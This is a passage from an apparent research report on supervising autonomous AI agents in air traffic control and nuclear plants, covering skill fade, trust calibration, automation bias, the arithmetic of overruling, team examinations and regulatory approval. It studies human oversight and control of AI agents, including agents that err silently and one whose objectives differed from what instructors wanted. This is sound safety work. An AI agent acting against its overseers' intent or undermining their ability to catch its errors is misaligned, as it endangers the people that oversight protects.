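Nuclear engineers also design plants to give operators time before they must act, which they call a grace period. The AP1000, an American reactor, can cool its core for 72 hours after a severe accident without operator action. A crew that takes over such a plant from a failed agent has time to check the instruments and ask for help.

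### Losing the skill

Operators can lose and regain situation awareness within minutes, but their skills fade over months and take much longer to rebuild. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that later generations won't have those skills.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. This is a bad sign for air traffic controllers, whose work is almost entirely mental tasks like these.

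More recent evidence comes from other professions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Within months of its introduction, their rate when working without it had fallen to 22.4 per cent. Changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

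In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, and the others averaged 67 per cent. Trainee controllers who learned beside an agent might therefore never acquire the skill they would need to take over from it.

Current licensing rules might not reveal this loss of practice. British controllers must work a minimum number of hours to keep an endorsement. If an agent handled nine aircraft in ten, a controller could log 100 hours but get only about 10 hours of practice. Regulators would have to count time spent controlling separately from time spent supervising.

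### Three remedies

Adaptive allocation moves work between person and machine as conditions change. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy temporarily gave people back a monitoring task that software had been doing. After the software resumed the task, the participants caught more of its failures than before. Adaptive allocation is difficult in air traffic control because every switch is a handover. A controller who took over for ten minutes at a time would spend a third of that time building the full picture. Systems that give the agent more work when traffic is heavy also take the controller out of the loop when a failure would be most dangerous.

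Scheduled manual work avoids most of these switches. Bainbridge suggested that operators take direct control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Controlling the whole sector for an hour would maintain skill better than scattered minutes of control, and would let a supervisor see whose skill was slipping. Managers would be tempted to schedule the hour when traffic was light, so controllers would still need a simulator to practise heavy traffic and sudden failures. The main drawback is losing the agent's benefits for that hour.

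Graceful shutdown makes the takeover easier, although it doesn't help with skill. An agent that detected a problem would stop accepting new flights, move existing ones to safe heights and keep control until a person accepted it. Mallard already does a limited version of this. When it can't solve a conflict, it separates the two aircraft and alerts a controller. But an agent can't shut down gracefully if its computer has crashed or it doesn't detect its own mistake. Ensured separation covers a computer crash, and a separate program that checks the agent's instructions could catch some of the mistakes.

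For an air traffic sector, scheduled manual work and graceful shutdown seem better than adaptive allocation, provided that the agent also keeps aircraft separated. Reactor crews have more time to absorb a change of control, so adaptive allocation would cause them fewer problems. They would still need simulator training, because an ordinary shift gives them almost no practice handling accidents.

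## When should operators trust an agent?

Unless an agent reports its own failure, the operator has to decide that it is wrong before taking back control. That decision depends partly on trust, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the agent in charge of a sector. A controller may rely on an agent they distrust because they have no time to check its work, or trust an agent but still control the sector by hand because setting the agent up would take too long.

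Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defines misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as relying on it too little. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

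Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, so control room operators should base their reliance on an agent on how reliable it is in the case at hand. By August 2025, Project Bluebird's Hawk agent delivered every aircraft at the right exit height but did not always ensure separation. A single level of trust in Hawk would therefore be too low for exit heights or too high for separation. A controller with calibrated trust would leave the exit heights to Hawk and keep checking the separation.

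### When overruling helps

Suppose an agent takes the right action 95 per cent of the time. The operator catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct actions. The team is then right this often:

0.95(1 − *f*) + 0.05*c*

If an agent is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator who catches 60 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct actions raises the team's accuracy to 96.1 per cent. If the operator wrongly overrules 4 per cent, the team's accuracy is 94.2 per cent, which is worse than the agent alone. The break-even point is about 3.2 per cent. In general, overruling helps only if more than half of the overruled actions are wrong.

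This gets harder as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct actions to spoil. For an operator who catches 60 per cent of errors, the limits are:

| Agent is right | Most correct actions the operator can overrule without making the team worse |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 7 |
| 95% | 1 in 32 |
| 99% | 1 in 165 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,665 |

Operators can't simply decide to catch more errors, because a more suspicious operator also overrules more good actions. Signal detection theory offers a standard model of this trade-off, in which good and bad actions give the operator impressions that follow two overlapping bell curves. If the operator's ability to tell them apart stays the same and only the level of suspicion changes, the results for the 95 per cent agent are:

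| Errors caught | Correct actions overruled | Team is right | Agent's errors that get through, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 30 |
| 60% | 2% | 96.1% | 20 |
| 80% | 7% | 92.2% | 10 |
| 90% | 15% | 85.0% | 5 |

The team gets its best score with the most trusting operator, who misses most of the agent's errors. This score is a poor way to choose an air traffic controller because its formula counts every mistake equally. A missed error may bring two aircraft too close together, whereas wrongly overruling a turn usually adds a few miles to the flight. If a missed error matters ten times as much as a wrong overruling, an operator who catches 60 per cent of errors can wrongly overrule nearly a third of the agent's correct actions and still be worth having.

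The formula also assumes that overruling an error always corrects it and that overruling a correct action always produces an error. This holds for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to trip a reactor. But an air traffic problem usually has several safe solutions, so a controller who rejects a good turn will probably choose another good one. If the controller's replacement is right nine times in ten, the operator who wrongly overruled 4 per cent of correct actions raises the team's score to 97.3 per cent instead of lowering it. Finally, the formula assumes that the operator sees every action in time to stop it and is equally alert all day. Neither is true of real operators, so the true value of *c* may be lower than a short experiment suggests.

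The share of errors that the operator misses, 1 − *c*, measures what researchers call misuse, and *f* measures what they call disuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that operators often do both. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two similar measures of reliance on AI advice. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people keep their own right answer when the advice is wrong, and "relative AI reliance" is how often they abandon their own wrong answer when the advice is right. These resemble *c* and 1 − *f*, but the experimenter must record the person's own answer before showing the advice. A controller supervising an agent may never form an answer of their own, so *c* and *f* are easier to measure in a control room.

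Lee and See's terms also help explain why average calibration isn't enough. The operator who brought the team to 96.1 per cent overruled 4.9 per cent of all actions, almost exactly the agent's error rate. Another operator could overrule 5 per cent of actions at random and seem just as well calibrated, but the team would be right only 90.5 per cent of the time. The second operator lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the ability to trust the agent more when it is more capable and less when it isn't.

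### How British controllers judge tools and colleagues

Controllers already have to judge when to trust their present tools. In *Trustworthy AI*, part of Project Bluebird, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) studied how controllers do this. They used ethnography, watching people at work and asking them about it. They observed two British operations rooms and simulator sessions for trainees. They also recorded discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college.

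One controller described a tool that showed possible conflicts when the controller wanted an aircraft to climb. At least half of these "were never conflicts", so controllers had to get good at picking out the real ones. Another controller thought that 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on", but had learned to be careful in particular situations after being caught out. Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern of high and low trust a tool's "trust contours". They conclude that a tool doesn't have to be perfect, as long as controllers know where it goes wrong and how to work around it.

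The many false warnings are unsurprising. Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often set alarms without considering how rare the danger is. If one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of conflicts but wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe pairs, about 95 per cent of its warnings will be false. False alarms often lead operators to underuse or ignore a tool, but the British controllers had kept using theirs and learned to filter its warnings.

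Controllers learned partly from each other. British controllers work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern, and members exchange tips about when a tool helps. Pooling experience matters most for rare faults. If an agent gives two instructions a minute and makes a particular error once in 100,000 instructions, a controller who spends 80 hours a month with it would see that error about once in ten months. A watch of 30 such controllers would see it about three times a month between them. But watches differ in how they use their tools, so one watch could learn to distrust an agent in a situation where another still relied on it.

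The study records what controllers believe about their tools, which may not be accurate. Nobody compared the controller's figure of 90 per cent with the tool's logs. Controllers remember the times a tool caused them trouble, but they may never learn about a bad suggestion that did no harm.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, extend this work to colleagues and institutions. They again drew on observations in two British operations rooms and on an unstated number of recorded interviews. When controllers agree how an aircraft will pass between sectors, they use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know, which can get flights through faster and with less fuel. They are more cautious, formal and explicit about their intentions with someone who has only recently qualified for the sector. Controllers also keep track of how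 busy their colleagues are and adjust their own controlling to help.

Controllers have at least a minimum of trust in all their colleagues, even those they have never worked with, because they trust the institution's training and assessment. When they doubt a tool, they recall situations where it has misled them or others, think about how it works, and compare it with other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone. Procter and Rouncefield call this combination of trust in colleagues, institutions and tools a "trust architecture", and argue that anyone introducing agents should adapt it rather than replace it.

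An agent would fit awkwardly into this arrangement. Controllers could check it like a tool, but it would also make decisions like a colleague, and they would have no way to tell when it was performing worse than usual. Whether the agent controls the sector under supervision or only gives advice, Procter and Rouncefield want the display to help the controller judge the agent's reliability in real time, so that the controller doesn't have to do all the adapting.

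### Could an agent earn an instructor's trust?

The 2025 study does not explain how a trainee earns an instructor's trust, but training on live traffic suggests an answer. The instructor can take over at any moment, so what they let the trainee do shows how much they trust the trainee. Early on, an instructor might step in when two aircraft are still far from a conflict, but later they might wait to see whether the trainee has noticed.

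Instructors also ask what the trainee intends to do next, to learn whether a good result came from a plan or luck. If a trainee admits to losing track of the traffic, the instructor has a reason to trust them when they say nothing.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust in an agent: its performance, the process by which it works and the purpose it serves. Performance is easier to measure in an agent than in a trainee, because testers can log every intervention by an instructor, replay the traffic and work out whether the intervention was needed. This would give real values of *c* and *f*. Process is harder to judge, because the instructor can no longer assume that the candidate thinks roughly as other people do. A trainee's purpose is usually obvious, since trainees want to keep aircraft apart and get a licence. An agent's purpose depends on what its developers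 told it to pursue, and Falcon's preference for short routes was not quite what the instructors wanted.

An agent could therefore earn something like the trust an instructor places in a trainee by working live traffic under supervision, if a regulator ever allowed it. It would need to signal doubt reliably as well as perform well. Mallard's alert when it cannot solve a conflict is a start, but instructors would learn to ignore such an alert if it came too often. Instructors can watch a trainee's habits change gradually, but they would have to re-establish their trust in an agent after each update.

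### Automation bias among professionals

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* defines automation bias as the tendency to defer to a machine despite evidence against it. This bias lowers *c* in the arithmetic above. Training and experience reduce it less than one might hope.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots through a simulated flight that included a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it was normal. When asked afterwards, they said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. About two-thirds remembered seeing some other sign of fire, although there had been none. This is a reason to be wary when operators say in interviews that they always check.

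In a more recent study from medicine, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right grade 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group still chose the wrong grade more than half the time. Radiologists also disagree about grades without any AI, so automation bias doesn't explain every wrong answer.

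Controllers may do better with tools they know well. Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 conflict alerts from American en route centres, of which 45 per cent were false. They found no sign that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them later. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. This is encouraging, but those controllers were still separating traffic themselves, not supervising an agent.

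CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers in the MAHALO trials of conflict advice were open to the software but reluctant to accept its solutions without inspecting them. That is the right attitude. However, the experimenters compared different ways of keeping aircraft apart and did not plant unsafe advice to see who would catch it, so the trials are better evidence of which advice controllers like than of automation bias.

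To measure *c* for an agent, researchers would have to insert errors into its work and count how many the controllers caught. The errors should be rare, because controllers who expect one every few minutes will check more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift. But if one action in 200 is wrong, an experiment needs 20,000 actions to produce 100 errors. At two actions a minute, that is about 167 hours of simulator time.

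### How much should a certificate raise trust?

A certificate should raise trust if good agents are more likely to get one than bad agents are. If half of all candidate agents are good enough for the job, and the examination passes 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest, an agent that passes has a 75 per cent chance of being good enough. If the examination passed only 5 per cent of the unsuitable agents, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Nobody can yet estimate these pass rates, because grades have been published for only two agents.

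Controllers initially trust a colleague on the basis of a certificate, then adjust that trust with experience. They treat newly qualified colleagues cautiously and formally, which is also a good way to treat an agent that has just passed an examination. Operators should rely on it for ordinary work, but they shouldn't take the shortcuts they would take with someone they have known for years.

A certificate could also lead controllers to trust an agent too much, and the team's overall score might not show this. Suppose controllers relax once the agent has passed. They now catch 30 per cent of its errors instead of 60, and wrongly overrule 0.5 per cent of its correct actions instead of 2. The team is still right 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 96.1 before, but 35 errors in every 1,000 actions now get through instead of 20. Managers might welcome the change, because controllers would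 overrule the agent less often.

Operators could also trust a good agent too little after seeing its first error. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that people initially expected an automated aid to be reliable, then distrusted even a good one after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when the aid didn't deserve it. The participants were students, and the trust of controllers who know their tools would probably change less after an error.

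A certificate would be less likely to make operators trust an agent too much or too little if it included the agent's grade for each competency and a list of its known weaknesses. For example, a controller who knows that an agent is sometimes late to separate crossing traffic can watch for that, which a pass alone wouldn't tell them to do.

### Where controllers' organisations stand

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds that "Trust cannot be prescribed; it must be earned". IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) lists what would earn it: reliable behaviour, openness about limitations, and a good fit with how controllers think and work. The working group sees promise for AI in forecasting and in processing speech and images, but suspects that researchers expect too much of it in separating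 aircraft.

Under IFATCA's standing policy, AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision" of the controller (*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability*, 2025). The policy would allow an agent that recommends actions but not one that controls a sector under supervision, even if the agent has passed an examination. The federation's reasons include fading skills and the need for controllers to cope when tools fail, and these would still apply however well the agent scored. But a controller who accepts every recommendation complies only formally, because the agent is in effect making the decisions.

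The legal position could encourage that. Under IFATCA's policy, controllers are not responsible when an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. If a controller rejects advice that seems wrong and separation is lost anyway, IFATCA expects that the controller will in practice take the blame. This gives controllers a personal reason to go along with the machine, so *c* would fall along with *f*. IFATCA wants clear rules on who is accountable, and thinks controllers should be free to decline an AI tool until such rules exist. Employers would also help by promising not to punish controllers who overrule an agent in good faith.

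This is not opposition to new technology. IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management* disputes the common belief that controllers oppose any change. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, announced that the federation had signed a joint statement supporting the digitalisation of European airspace.

The American controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), appears to have no comparable published policy on AI. NATCA reported in September 2025 that its safety chair, John Murdock, had said controllers did not use AI in their daily work, though it was being considered for analysing and summarising reports (NATCA, 2025). The union "strongly supports" the FAA's plan to replace ageing radar, software and communications, according to NATCA's *NIW Today 2026* (2026), but that support is for better equipment rather than agents.

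NATCA also has a say in IFATCA's position. Its members hold elected posts there, including the chair of the technical and operational committee, and NATCA (2026) quotes Murdock as saying that this lets American controllers shape global policy. In the United States, NATCA representatives work with the FAA on introducing new systems, a role NATCA (2025) calls "a seat at the table". The union complained that the FAA had not given it this role for SMART.

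## How could a mixed team be tested as a team?

A controller and an agent could each pass an examination and still work badly together. The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an Oxford-led trial in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the public chatbots that did very well on their own.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever help they would normally use at home.

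Given the whole scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 and 44.2 per cent of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

Part of the loss came from people's first messages to the models, which left out important information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of all the conversations. In about half of those, people then left the right suggestion out of their answer.

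Examination scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions, styled on medical licensing examinations. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions but its users scored under 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

A controller and an agent should lose much less information, because the agent reads the radar data directly. Controllers are also far better at judging a proposed turn than most people are at judging a diagnosis, and the models in the trial are now old. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well a controller would work with an agent, but it is a good reason to measure the team directly.

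### Do people and AI usually do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

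Two tasks from one of the experiments show how both can happen:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to accept the AI's answer. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). This fits the earlier calculation about overruling, in which a better agent gives the operator more correct actions to overrule by mistake.

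Three studies from 2026 qualify these findings somewhat. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same papers and found that the typical experiment had one session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. When participants received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcome, teams tended to beat their better member (*g* = 0.30, though the estimate was uncertain). With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (*g* = −0.31). No experiment had varied only the feedback, so the difference may have another cause.

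In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working with a chatbot raised their scores by an estimated 16 to 24 percentage points, and they improved even on questions the chatbot could not answer alone. But in a second dataset, 1,621 people received advice they could not discuss, and the teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. An agent that only issues instructions is closer to the second case.

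They also found that skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at working alone. At least 38 per cent of the variation in the first could not be predicted from the second. If the same is true of controllers, their existing grades would be an incomplete guide to who should work with an agent.

The largest study is less encouraging. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This favours giving an agent some of the flights over having a person check its every move, but the finding is exploratory.

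Trained operators should do better than people who have had 30 trials, but they may not get much useful feedback. If a controller overrules an agent's turn and the aircraft pass safely, nobody finds out whether the agent's turn would have been safe too. A simulator could show the controller by replaying the exercise with the agent's turn.

If nobody would let the agent work alone, a regulator should compare the mixed team with today's two human controllers. The team could be safer than they are even if it does worse than the agent alone. Testers should still measure the agent alone, because if the team makes dangerous errors more often than the agent does, the person is not working as a safeguard.

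### Integrated system validation

Nuclear regulators already have a method, called integrated system validation, for testing crew, procedures and control room together against preset performance criteria. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out the method for the NRC. The current requirements are in NUREG-0711, a 2012 guide that O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still cite for the NRC's detailed review procedures. Validation uses a sample of operators to grade the control room, whereas the simulator test for a licence grades the operators in a control room that regulators have already accepted.

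Under NUREG-0711, the NRC expects the company to test with people like those who will work in the room, such as licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers. The company may not pick its best crews or people who took part in earlier evaluations. The testers may work for the same company as the designers, but they must not have helped with the design. The simulator has to reproduce the whole control room, including its noise, its lighting and the delay before a reading appears.

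The scenarios cover normal running, equipment failures and accidents. Several of the required situations would suit a test of an agent: monitoring an important automatic system, taking manual control from it, changing shifts, and coping with a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. Some scenarios should provoke errors to see whether the crew recovers. The company must not fill the test with textbook accidents or events that it expects to go well.

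Before the test, the company defines a pass for each scenario. It measures what happened to the plant, whether the crew completed its main tasks, and the crew's situation awareness and workload. It uses pass/fail measures to decide whether the design is acceptable, and diagnostic measures to help explain why a crew struggled.

Awareness and workload are the hardest to measure. In *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), operators of a gas-cooled reactor rated both after each simulator run. The workload score was the average of six ratings out of 100, covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance (reversed). Such ratings are easy to collect, but an operator who has missed a falling water level may still feel well informed. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative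 Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) instead combines eye tracking with simulator logs. Eye tracking can show that an operator looked at a reading, but not that they understood it.

Validation has supported large changes in staffing. In 2021, after simulator trials with crews, the NRC accepted the reactor company NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one room. If a crew misses a criterion, the company records a "human engineering discrepancy", assesses it and corrects it if necessary, so validation often produces a list of things to fix rather than a pass or fail.

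### What a few crews can show

The main weakness of validation is the small number of crews. The eye-tracking study had 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, in teams of two or three, so it had at most 20 teams. A plant commonly has only five or six crews.

If *n* crews all succeed in a scenario, the 95 per cent upper bound on the proportion of crews that would fail is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

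| Crews tested, all successful | Share of crews that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Giving the same eight crews more scenarios tests the design more widely, but it reveals little about how other crews would differ.

Measuring how much time the crews had to spare helps much more. Suppose eight crews must isolate a leak within 10 minutes, and they take 6 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 1 minute. If the times follow a normal distribution, testers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of crews would finish within 9.2 minutes (the average plus 3.19 standard deviations). If they recorded only passes and failures, they would need 59 crews to show as much. The weak point is the assumption of a normal distribution, because a crew that misdiagnoses the leak may take an hour.

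### Experiments with AI support

Few control-room experiments have isolated the effect of AI support, but the design of *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible. In the experiment, 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had a basic alarm system. The second had an improved version that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI decision support. The effect of the AI is therefore the difference between the third and fourth groups.

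Each participant faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, the participant had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes amid a flood of alarms.

Amazu and colleagues found that some measures in ordinary plant logs predicted who would succeed. The logs record such things as how quickly a person reacts and how many procedures they open. In a team examination, examiners could use these measures to spot a struggling operator without attaching sensors to anyone.

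The experiment is weaker evidence about the AI itself. With 23 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference, about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. None of the three faults was in the AI, so the scenarios were not designed to show what people do when it is wrong. Xiao and colleagues' trial of NuHF-Claw, described earlier, was much smaller and had no comparison group.

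### Crews made of language models

Using simulated crews would solve the shortage of people for these tests. *TEAM-SimHRA*, the system that replayed the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, gives three copies of one language model different ranks, knowledge and habits. The copies take turns speaking as they receive information about the plant, which is timed to match the original accident.

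In the Three Mile Island runs that met all the criteria, the crew found the right diagnosis after an average of 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in the real accident. This match is less impressive than it first seems. Each round of conversation stood for about 10 minutes, and every valid run gave a delay between 130 and 140 minutes. A hidden moderator also sent the agents private corrections when they strayed from history, most often at Three Mile Island because they were about to abandon the mistaken diagnosis too soon. The language model's training data probably included accounts of the accident, which would have made the right diagnosis easier to find.

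The simulated people also varied too little. In every valid run of both accidents, the system scored suppression of dissent at 100 per cent. Every run that failed the criteria failed on the share of incorrect procedures, which a language model had scored erratically.

The medical trial had a similar problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' success in a given scenario did not predict real people's success at all.

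Simulated crews could still help examiners prepare a test. They could show whether a scenario runs properly, or which questions a crew might ask by telephone, so that examiners can write the answers beforehand. They can't replace operators in measuring how often a tired person misses a fault, because the designers of the simulated crew would have to assume that rate.

### An illustrative team examination

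A team examination could use the airspace, half-hour exercises and instructors from the controllers' course, but it would also need situations that MBT leaves out. The design below is a hypothetical example, and instructors would need to adjust its time limits. Each situation comes in two versions.

In one test, the agent makes an error while its display looks normal. It clears a flight to climb through the altitude of a crossing aircraft, and the examiners block the turn that should have kept the two aircraft apart. In a second version, the agent does something unusual but safe, to check whether the controller overrules everything unfamiliar.

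One test could stage a disagreement in two versions. In the first, a neighbouring sector tells the controller by telephone that a flight must stay high, but the agent starts the flight's descent. In the second, the agent correctly objects to the controller's plan because a flight is climbing more slowly than the controller has noticed.

A mixed team could be tested on a handover under load, in two versions. In the first, a new controller takes over with 11 aircraft on the frequency, some of which the agent is controlling. In the second, the agent hands all its aircraft to a controller who is already busy.

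One test could examine how the team handles losing its agent, in two versions. In the first, the agent stops after 20 quiet minutes and an alarm sounds. In the second, it stops without warning and its last plan stays on the screen.

| Exercise | Behaviour to observe | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Silently wrong agent | The controller notices the unsafe clearance and replaces it | The team ensures separation again before the conflict alert sounds |
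| Disagreement | The controller and the agent share the missing fact, or the controller openly takes the aircraft | They settle on the safe plan within a minute in both versions, and no pilot receives conflicting instructions |
| Handover under load | Before accepting, the controller states who controls each aircraft and what remains to be done | The controller makes no mistakes about either, and the team ensures separation for the next 10 minutes |
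| Lost agent | The controller notices, warns neighbouring sectors and deals with the most urgent aircraft first | Neighbours know within a minute of the stop, no aircraft lose separation, and the controller has ensured separation throughout the sector within four minutes |

The four minutes allowed are slightly more than the 3.26 minutes that London controllers took to get the full picture. The test would record needless overruling of a safe clearance as a diagnostic measure but not count it as a failure, because it usually adds only a few miles to a flight. The disagreement has two versions, and a controller who either always or never gives way to the agent would fail one of them.

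These exercises cover the three levels of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. The first tests error detection, and the last two test handover. The disagreement exercise tests whether the pair can do better than either member alone, since each knows something the other doesn't.

When a team fails, examiners need to know which member to improve. They could copy the traffic at the moment the agent stops and simulate the next 15 minutes without further instructions, much as Mallard does when it checks a plan. If aircraft already in the sector lose separation in the simulation, the agent left the controller a conflict to resolve within that time. Otherwise, the examiners should look at what the controller did next and at any new arrivals.

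Testers should also run the exercises with two controllers and no agent. In the first exercise, an instructor could sit in the second seat and give the same unsafe clearance that the agent gives. This would show whether controllers catch an agent's mistake as often as a colleague's.

Examiners could mix the eight versions with four uneventful exercises, so that controllers don't expect a trap every time. Each team would then need six hours in the simulator, or 120 hours for 20 teams, not counting the comparison with human pairs. Even if all 20 caught the unsafe clearance, up to 14 per cent of such teams in general might still miss it, so examiners should also record how long before the alert each team acted.

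Repeating all this after every software update would be expensive. For changes to a plant, NUREG-0711 sensibly calls for new validation if the change alters the operators' tasks or makes them more demanding, but not if its effect on workload and error is likely to be negligible. By that rule, a new colour on the agent's display might not need another examination, but a revision like the one that changed how early Hawk moved aircraft probably would.

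## Would a regulator license the agent or approve it as equipment?

A regulator would still have to authorise the agent before it controlled anything real, however well a mixed team did in such an examination. Regulators license people who have demonstrated competence, but they approve equipment on evidence of how it was designed, built and tested. Under present law, an agent in either example control room would have to be approved as equipment. Under British rules, controllers' licences go to people who meet age and medical requirements, and the US Atomic Energy Act defines a reactor operator as an "individual" who manipulates the controls.

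### What each route covers

| Question about the agent | Operator's licence | Equipment approval |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work the way professionals do? | Yes, in a few observed exercises | Only if someone can write the requirement down |
| How did its makers design and train it? | No | Yes |
| What happens when a part fails? | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Can it work with colleagues? | Partly | Only if the approval covers people as well |
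| Is it still good enough years later? | Periodic assessment | Monitoring and review of changes |
| Who loses something if it fails? | The operator | The maker or the company using it |

Engineers normally get equipment approved by listing what it must do and showing that it does each thing. That works for "keep aircraft 5 miles apart", but nobody has managed to write a requirement for orderly traffic. Software that learns from data is also harder to approve this way, because its behaviour comes partly from the data and not only from a list of requirements.

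The equipment route therefore tends to miss evidence that an examination would supply. A regulator should approve the agent as equipment and require the examination as part of the evidence. A separate licence would add little, since an agent has no livelihood to lose. Suspending an agent's approval would stop every copy, much like grounding an aircraft type, while suspending a controller's licence removes one person from one position.

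### Cooperation and collaboration in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, classifies AI by how much authority it has. In EASA's March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Level 1 software helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. Level 2 software can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 software has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or plays no part.

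EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. A cooperating system helps a person achieve their goal, and its designers fix the division of work in advance. A collaborating system shares a goal with the person, and the two can redivide the work as conditions change. For example, an agent that always handled level flights above 35,000 feet would be cooperating with the controller. If it could also take four climbing flights because the controller had become busy, it would be collaborating.

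Collaboration requires the human and the agent to communicate and share an understanding of the situation, but EASA says cooperation doesn't imply a shared understanding. This seems too lenient for air traffic control. A controller who may have to override a cooperating agent at any moment needs to know what it is doing, even if its share of the work never changes. EASA does require the agent to give feedback on its actions, and a regulator would have to check that the feedback was enough for the controller to take over.

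Keane and colleagues place Project Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3. This is awkward because EASA considers that Levels 1 and 2 don't change the current accountability arrangements, but that Level 3 would require it to reconsider them.

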